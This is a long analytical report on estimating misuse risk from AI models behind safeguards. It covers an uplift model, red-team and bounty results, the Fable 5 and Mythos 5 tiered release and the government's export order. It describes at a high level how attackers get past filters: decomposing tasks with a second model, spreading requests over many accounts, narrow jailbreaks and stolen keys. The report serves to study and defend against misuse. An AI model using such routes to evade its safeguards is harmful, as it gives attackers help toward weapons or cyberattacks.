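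A separate red team works out how much time to add by trying to open new accounts despite the identity checks. Since the team can't break the law, experts adjust the result for illegal methods that an attacker might use. The developer needs to do this only once for each set of identity checks. The time needed to get *r* requests answered is then

*E*(*r*) = *s*(*r*) + *b*(*r*) × *c*

where *s* is the time spent searching for ways past the safeguards, *b* is the number of bans and *c* is the time a new account costs. A refusal test provides information about *s*, but none about *c*.

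### From hours to risk

The uplift model compares the risk without the assistant, with an assistant that answers everything, and with the guarded assistant. For each case, experts estimate *p*(*t*), the chance that a novice succeeds after spending time *t* on the project. They also estimate the number of attempts per year *a*, the damage from a success *D*, and the distribution *f*(*t*) of the time that novices are willing to spend. The yearly risk is

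*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Uplift is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk without any assistant. (The paper's printed formula for the risk without an assistant contains the success curve for the unguarded one. This is probably a slip, since the text defines a separate curve for that case.)

The red team's results shift the success curve to the right. If a novice with an unguarded assistant makes *Q* requests a day, then

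*p*_guarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unguarded(*r*/*Q*)

Suppose someone asks two questions a day and has a 5% chance of success after 20 answers. Without safeguards, they reach that chance in ten days. If getting past the safeguards for those 20 answers takes another 15 days, they reach it on day 25, and some people will have given up by then.

The formula can give a negative uplift when the safeguards are very strong, because it assumes that a novice keeps using the guarded assistant even when other tools would work better. A careful developer would assume that the novice switches to those tools.

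### An illustrative example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the calculation works. An attacker needs ten hours to find ways past the safeguards, and the provider bans them eight times along the way. The time attackers will spend trying follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 40 hours, so the share who persist for at least *E* hours is e^(−*E*/40).

Attackers who persist with the assistant have a 5% chance of success, while those who give up on it have a 1% chance with other tools. The assistant therefore raises each persistent attacker's chance of success by four percentage points.

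| | New account costs half an hour | New account costs ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Replacing eight accounts | 4 hours | 80 hours |
| Total | 14 hours | 90 hours |
| Attackers who persist | 70% | 11% |
| Extra successes per 100 attempts | 2.8 | 0.4 |

The model and its refusals are the same in both columns, which differ only in how hard it is to get a new account. If there were 100 attempts a year and the developer's limit were one extra success, the service would exceed the limit in the first column and stay below it in the second.

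The example leaves out the time the rest of the project takes, but with an exponential distribution this doesn't change the percentages. Of the attackers who would have stayed long enough to finish with an unguarded assistant, 70% or 11% also stay long enough to get past the safeguards.

### Testing after release

Safeguards can become less effective after release, when many more people look for weaknesses and share what they find. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer commit to releasing the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. The developer also commits to keeping the red team working after release, with months to search and enough money to buy any jailbreak that a novice could afford. If the estimate is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer must improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month.

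They use a simulation to check whether a month is fast enough for the developer to respond. In the simulation, novices start projects at random times. Then somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly any request, and the safeguards stop working altogether. With the example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold, because novices need time to make use of the answers. The developer would have time to act, but only if real projects are as slow as the simulation assumes.

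### The claims behind the safety case

The safety case arranges this evidence under numbered claims. The table lists the main claims and shows which depend on assumptions about the whole system.

| Claim | What it asserts | Whole-system assumption |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The assistant doesn't raise one class of risk above the threshold | This is the conclusion |
| C1 | It could do so only by helping novices along one pathway | Yes, about who the attackers are and how they could cause harm |
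| C2.1 | The developer corrects problems within a month | Yes, about detection and response |
| C2.2.1 | The main red-team test doesn't overstate the protection | Partly, since the tested safeguards must match those in use |
| C2.2.2 | The ban test doesn't overstate the cost of a new account | Yes, about identity checks |
| C2.2.3 | The uplift model doesn't understate the current risk | Yes, about attackers' persistence and alternatives |
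| C2.2.4 | The model also covers a sudden failure of the safeguards over the next month | Yes, about how fast attackers make progress |
| C2.3 | The risk forecast for the next month is below the threshold | No further assumption |
| C3 | The safeguards stay in place and keep working | Yes, about how the company runs the service |

C1 is the most important of these assumptions. If skilled groups or a second pathway also matter, the conclusion could be false even if every later claim is true. Yet the only evidence listed for C1 is experts' assessment of capability evaluations, which test the model by itself. These evaluations can show which tasks the model does well enough to be dangerous, but they reveal little about who would use it.

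### Where the bypass routes enter

The estimate accounts for extra accounts through *c*, the cost of replacing a banned one. This works for an attacker who uses one account at a time and replaces it when banned, but less well for one who spreads requests over many accounts so that none looks suspicious. The second attacker's number of bans, *b*, may be close to zero, and Sun's proof about unlinked accounts implies that the provider may be unable to raise it without also blocking ordinary customers.

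The estimate accounts for decomposition because the red team is free to split requests. Suppose that, in the illustrative example, splitting the task adds ten hours but avoids every ban. The task then takes 20 hours in total, and 61% of attackers persist however much a new account costs. Without splitting, expensive accounts had reduced that share to 11%, so splitting removes most of their benefit.

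The evaluation would reveal this only if someone on the red team were good at splitting tasks. Clymer and colleagues would hire contractors for their skill at evading safeguards, but splitting a biology question into harmless parts that are still useful also takes some knowledge of biology. An open-weight model could split the question, as in Brown's experiments, so a developer could at least tell the red team to try that.

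The method only partly covers attackers who combine two models. Red teamers may use other AI models, but what they submit for grading must come from the assistant's own answers. If the attack in the code study by Jones and colleagues were graded under these rules, the grader would see only the strong model's harmless program, and the red team would get little or no credit.

Attackers can also use an open-weight model instead of the assistant, so the baseline estimate of risk without the assistant should include such models. If a free model raised the baseline in the example from 1% to 4%, the assistant with cheap accounts would add only 0.7 successes per 100 attempts instead of 2.8.

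The paper leaves out fine-tuning services. For a fine-tuned model, the developer would need to re-estimate both the success curve and the time it takes to evade the safeguards. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives fine-tuning as an example of a new kind of access that would lead the company to reassess its safeguards before offering it.

Stolen access is hard to include in the calculation. Experts could treat it as a cheap, illegal way to replace an account, but some approved customers can use Claude without the filters that block help with weapons. A thief with one of their keys wouldn't need to search for a jailbreak.

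### How much depends on guesses

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Experts have to estimate how many people will try to cause harm, how long they will persist and how likely they are to succeed, all from very few real cases. The model's results can depend heavily on these guesses. If attackers in the illustrative example persisted for 200 hours on average instead of 40, 93% would get past the safeguards with cheap accounts and 64% with expensive ones. Even with expensive accounts, there would then be 2.6 extra successes a year, above the limit of one.

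They reply that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none, and that a developer can choose cautious values. They also warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

The model is more convincing as a way to compare safeguards than as proof that the risk is acceptable. Making accounts more expensive can't increase the share of attackers who persist, whatever the distribution looks like, so the developer can tell which option is better without exact numbers. But the safety case has to show that the risk is below a threshold, and whether it is depends on the numbers.

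Experiments with people could replace some of the guesses. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that such experiments should become standard practice for measuring misuse uplift. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%. Every participant in the Opus 4 group still made critical errors.

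A trial that scores volunteers' written plans is much better evidence than an expert's guess, but the scores don't measure the chance of completing a project that takes months. Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to infer from such results how much a model would help in the real world. A trial with volunteers also can't show how long someone who really wanted to build a weapon would persist.

### Attackers who aren't novices

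A novice in this safety case has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Many of the people in Anthropic's threat reports don't fit that description, since they worked for governments or companies, or were trained scientists.

Restricting the case to novices makes sense if skilled groups could follow the same pathway without AI. Anthropic reasons similarly about known biological and chemical weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) isn't persuaded, arguing that making a task much easier matters even for a group that could already do it. That seems right when skilled people's time limits how many attacks they can attempt.

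A developer could write a second safety case for skilled attackers, but would need a red team at least as skilled. Anthropic acknowledges in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it may in future need to stop attackers more sophisticated than its current methods can simulate. By January 2027, it hopes to have an internal red-teaming method that finds more vulnerabilities than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty.

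For novices, the problem is more manageable. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, which is more than a novice could offer under this definition. But the bounty doesn't stop people from giving jailbreaks away for free.

### Attacks that change faster than the safeguards

The one-month response works only if attackers need longer than that to cause serious harm. Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause such harm, and they leave fast-moving threats to later work. Many cyberattacks are probably fast-moving threats, since parts of the 2025 spying campaign took Claude only hours.

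Biological weapons projects are slower, but the attacker may not need help throughout. As thezvi points out, someone may be held up by a single problem that one conversation could solve. Anthropic says it is somewhat uncertain about this but expects people with months to spend to benefit more from sustained help.

The risk model also treats attempts as independent, which stops being true when somebody publishes a jailbreak that everyone can use. Continued testing is meant to catch such jailbreaks, and there is some evidence that quick repairs can work. Anthropic trained a filter on variations of attacks from the first half of a red-teaming exercise, and the success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training the new filter took less than an hour, although deploying it could take days.

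Repairs in the actual service were slower. By February 2026, Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent jailbreaks found by its bug bounty and outside testers, but the fixes had taken longer than it had hoped. A developer making Clymer's safety case would have to show how long its repairs take in practice, rather than how fast it can retrain a filter.

### What Anthropic has estimated

Anthropic's reports contain several of the inputs for such an estimate. But in May 2025, Anthropic declined to quantify the risk of AI helping people acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, arguing that no solid real-world statistics existed to support a figure. It chose instead to identify the most likely paths to harm and place significant obstacles in them.

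The same report includes the kind of timing data that Clymer's method needs. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier version of the filters on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four answered all eight. Those four needed an average of 50 hours each, and at least 33. The last question alone took each of them at least three hours of active work.

The 50-hour average probably understates the effort a typical attacker would need, because it leaves out everyone who failed. But Anthropic warned that the filters in its service were smaller than the tested ones and might be easier to get past.

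Anthropic also forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. As of February 2026, it knew of none that had been publicly available since it launched the upgraded filters in May 2025. This is encouraging, though Anthropic acknowledged that its searches of private forums might have missed some.

The February report assesses the company's activities as a whole instead of one model, and considers stolen keys, stolen model weights and harmless-looking questions as well as jailbreaks. It still expresses its conclusion in words instead of numbers, rating the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". For harmless-looking questions, it bases this conclusion on the filters being designed to limit such tactics. That design is a reason to expect some protection, but a measured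 result would be more convincing, since Brown's experiments showed that useful sub-questions can be hard to recognise.

In July 2026, Anthropic proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks. The rating combines how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The scale could help a developer decide what to fix first, but it doesn't estimate how many people will attack or how long they will keep trying.

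The scale also measures what a bypass adds to the tools attackers have now, whereas the 2025 report measured added harm against the tools they would have had in 2023. On the scale, a jailbreak that let a model find the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today, because every scanner detects that flaw. The report's fixed baseline avoids the "boiling frog" problem, in which small increases in risk add up unnoticed.

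Anthropic's August 2026 report included some numerical estimates of risk, according to thezvi. For new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, it gave each potential attacker a 1% to 10% chance of trying to develop one and each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success. If an attempt succeeded, the chance that somebody would use the weapon was 5% to 20% per decade. The report put the total risk at no more than about 1 in 50 per decade, with other estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. The ranges would give those totals if there were ten potential attackers.

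These numbers estimate how likely a catastrophe is, not how much the safeguards reduce that likelihood. None of the three steps uses the time a red team needed or the cost of a new account. thezvi also thinks several of the probabilities are too low, and the disagreement would be hard to settle with so few real cases.

The August report also disclosed a failure that bears directly on claim C3, that the safeguards stay in place. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an account of the document on the security blog ai.rud.is, the filters against biological weapons were off from May 2025 until April 2026 for an entire group of users, roughly 50,000 people working for outside companies that supply Anthropic with human feedback on its models. Only those companies had vetted the workers, who had about 133 million exchanges with the models.

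The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so nothing reached Anthropic's reviewers. Anthropic later had a model check the stored conversations. The model flagged 62 that weren't part of red teaming, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. Anthropic still raised its risk rating for this kind of weapon, though no higher than "low". It had published the February report, which gave a lower rating, while the filters were still off for these users. A red team could have measured the public service's filters perfectly during those months without discovering the gap.

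## One model released with two levels of access (Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026)

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company released Fable 5 to the general public with filters covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Mythos 5 has the same weights, but Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity filters and offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. A capability test of the underlying model gives the same result for both products, so it can't determine who should have access to which.

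When the filters flag a request on the claude.ai website, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. API customers get a refusal unless they have set up a similar fallback. In early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions had no fallback. Anthropic admits that it made the filters stricter than ideal in order to release the model sooner, so they also catch harmless requests.

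### What the filters hold back

Anthropic ran its cybersecurity capability tests on Mythos 5 with the safeguards off. Since Opus 4.8 takes over when Fable 5's filters respond, the difference between Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's scores shows roughly how much capability the filters withhold. The table gives percentages from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

| Test | What it measures | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Difference |
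|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Attempts that produce a working attack from known crashes | 88.4 | 8.8 | 79.6 |
| ExploitBench | Progress towards a full attack on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78 | 40 | 38 |
| OSS-Fuzz | Open-source targets where the model finds a flaw and gains some control over memory | 32.4 | 18.2 | 14.2 |
| CyberGym | Known flaws that the model reproduces from a description | 83.8 | 78.1 | 5.7 |

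Getting past the filters would raise the score by almost 80 points for building a working Firefox attack, but by less than six for reproducing a flaw from its description. The first figure overstates the danger to ordinary Firefox users because the test left out the browser's sandbox and other defences.

AISI also tested early versions of Mythos 5 on simulated company networks. The model completed a weakly defended network in six of ten attempts. It never completed a similar network with basic security measures, though it got as far as step 21 of 23. AISI judged that the model could attack small, weakly secured company networks once it was inside, and warned that its simulations had no active defenders.

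The evidence on biology was harder to interpret. In one exercise, six biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI expert and the model to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the teams with general microbiologists beat all three specialist teams. Expert graders estimated that the work, which took 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Six teams is a very small sample, and the time saved is only the graders' estimate, but the result suggests that the model made up for missing expertise.

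Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons because the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop them. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and it expected that Mythos 5 could materially improve a well-resourced expert team's chances of success. It therefore sent most of Fable 5's biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8.

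### How well the filters held

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scored almost the same on the standard refusal test. Fable 5, with its filters on, gave a harmless response to 96.94% of harmful requests, and Mythos 5, with no such filters, to 97.09%, a difference within the margin of error. The test covers 16 policy areas, many of them outside the fields that the new filters protect. A developer with only this score would have had no reason to release one version to everyone and restrict the other.

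Tests of the filters gave a much clearer result. On ExploitBench, the cyber filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic concludes that Fable gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8. That seems broadly right for long tasks, although 27 turns might be enough to get useful help with a shorter one.

Anthropic also tested decomposition, using a version of Claude Opus 4.7 that doesn't refuse. This version tried to get another model to complete short cyber tasks, and it could split them into smaller pieces and start again after a block. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks against the public Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. Anthropic's February risk report lacked a measured result of this kind for harmless-looking questions, though this test covers cybersecurity and not biology.

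The test measures how well the filters resist splitting, not how much an attacker would gain from it. Anthropic chose tasks that Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so the attacking model could probably have done most of them alone. Jones and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the attacker's own model can't finish the task without help.

People outside the company had mixed success:

- A public bug bounty drew about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work. It produced two jailbreaks for particular tasks and no universal one. Participants attacked Opus 4.8 with filters similar to Fable's.
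- A smaller private bounty on Fable itself received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. Participants in both bounties lacked API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks.
- AISI found a jailbreak for single cyber questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it sometimes got Fable to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get whole long tasks completed.

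AISI was still testing the model when Anthropic released it. The early progress its testers made in so little time is the strongest evidence against relying on the filters alone.

### Why the US government stepped in

On 12 June, three days after the release, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Wider identity checks might have let it keep serving some customers, but would have reduced their privacy.

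Lutnick's letter gave no basis for the restriction, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), but it cited laws that let the government control exports of civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. The fullest public explanation comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in downplaying the problem.

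Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a way past Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

According to Anthropic, a bypass did play a part. It was a narrow jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a particular behaviour instead of a whole class of them, and the researchers used it to defeat the same filters that Anthropic had tested. This was not one of the routes this report has followed, as Anthropic describes no fine-tuning, second model or network of accounts.

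Anthropic then checked whether other models could do the same work. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker essentially nothing new, and *p*(*C*) − *p*(*O*) for these tasks was close to zero.

Part of the explanation is that Anthropic's filters deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" makes it more likely that a request that slips through is still fairly safe. Anthropic says the Amazon finding falls within this margin. In its first response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, because no provider can prevent every such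 jailbreak.

The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* gives the best argument on the other side. Anthropic itself had decided that the model was too dangerous to release without safeguards. If people could easily get past those safeguards, the public version would pose much the same danger, and the government would have reason to act. This argument depends on how easy a serious jailbreak is, and the Amazon report contains little evidence on that. AISI's results are more relevant, and they were already in the system card when Anthropic released the model.

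The government never published a standard that would settle the matter. On 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo wrote to the Commerce Department to ask what criteria it would use to restore access. In July, the official in charge of export controls told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

### How access came back

The unfiltered version, Mythos 5, returned first. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of named organisations and their foreign employees to use it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had assessed "diversion risks", presumably the chance that access would reach the wrong people. Fable 5, the filtered version, stayed offline for several more days. The government knew who would be using Mythos, which helps explain a sequence that makes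 little sense if one looks only at the model.

On 30 June, the department dropped the licence requirement for both models, ending what Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff. Fable was back the next day, apparently with the same weights, since Anthropic describes changes only to the service and to its dealings with the government.

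The main change was a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, faster reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Outsiders can't easily check this. According to the Center for AI Safety, officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier that month to stop publishing its evaluations.

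Anthropic says the next version, Fable 5.1, allows some searching for software vulnerabilities that was previously forbidden. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

### Who qualifies for the less restricted version

Anthropic first offered Mythos 5 to organisations that already had access to its predecessor, Mythos Preview, including cyber defenders and providers of critical software. It also planned a broader programme to which security organisations could apply, and a separate one for a small number of life scientists. The life sciences programme would remove the biology and chemistry filters but keep the cyber filters, so that researchers working on vaccines, for example, wouldn't also get the model's hacking capabilities.

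The launch announcement describes the kinds of organisation that qualify but not the checks they undergo. The June licence covered organisations and their employees, rather than individuals the government had vetted. Approving an organisation is a reasonable way to judge purpose, but it leaves the organisation to control who uses its access and to keep its keys safe.

Vetted users remain subject to some monitoring. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' platforms, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Stateful monitoring, which Brown's experiments showed can help, can draw on these records. But a biological project may take months. If someone asked one question every five weeks, each would be deleted before the next arrived, and Anthropic could not connect them unless it kept a record of its suspicions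 for longer than the text. Stored records also help only if somebody looks at them, and nothing from Anthropic's contract workers reached its reviewers while their filters were off.

OpenAI has taken a similar approach with its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, launched in February 2026. Individual security professionals could qualify by verifying their identity, and companies could request access for a whole team. This reaches many more defenders than a list of chosen partners, including people who work alone. However, verifying someone's identity doesn't reveal what they intend to do with the model, and approving more people creates more accounts worth stealing.

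OpenAI has been more selective with its strongest models. It released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on the day Mythos 5 returned, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had asked OpenAI to limit the release. OpenAI later limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity work in a similar way.

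The idea predates these programmes. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink suggested weighing different levels of access to AI tools for biology against the benefits of open release. Google DeepMind's 2025 proposal to vet users of dual-use capabilities applied much the same reasoning to other fields. Biology suits tiered access fairly well, because most people never need advanced help with viruses and those who do usually work for an institution that can vouch for them.

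### A capability test with the safeguards off

A December 2026 AISI result shows why a capability score can't settle such decisions. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over a simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had strong security settings and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

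This is strong evidence of ability, and AISI says it supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. Someone who stole the weights, or found a complete way around the safeguards, could attempt sophisticated attacks for less than the price of a cheap phone. But the network had no active defenders, whereas a real company might notice the attack and stop it. A setup error also gave the models extra access at the start.

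AISI also ran the test with OpenAI's safeguards off, so the result can't show what a member of the public could get from the service. Suppose two providers offer the same model, but one's safeguards stop half of all attackers and the other's stop 999 in 1,000. Both would get the same score on this test, although 500 times as many attackers would get through at the first.

If open-weight models still trail closed ones by the four to seven months that AISI estimated in July, attackers could have comparable models without safeguards by mid-2027. It may take longer, because the estimate predates Astra and open-weight models lagged furthest on long network attacks.

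### The pause of November 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had found that its misuse filters did not yet meet the standard it thought more capable models required, and it had delayed some launches as a result.

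Johnson's article partly conflates the pause on releases with Anthropic's separate decision to delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic delayed training mainly to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. The pause on releases matters more for misuse by customers.

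Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Anthropic's pause on releasing its next model applies that view more strictly than its June release of Fable, which went ahead while AISI was still making progress against the model's filters. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others.

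In the passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei doesn't say what result would end the pause. Without a stated threshold, such as how many hours a red team must need to get past the filters or what share of split tasks the filters must stop, outsiders can't tell whether the filters have improved enough or the company has lost patience. The pause also covers only general release, so vetted customers could still get new models.

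Critics mostly object that Anthropic's measures are too small for the danger. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that getting risk very low would require many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

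Amodei also hopes for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy Anthropic's good practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this also encourages rivals to race towards more powerful AI, while even Anthropic's standards remain "woefully inadequate". But he accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice.

These objections mainly concern losing control of future AI, which better misuse filters wouldn't prevent, so they give little reason to think Anthropic was wrong to wait for the filters. A more direct problem is that attackers can switch models, as Zhipu's researchers did. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker filters, Anthropic's pause will prevent little misuse.
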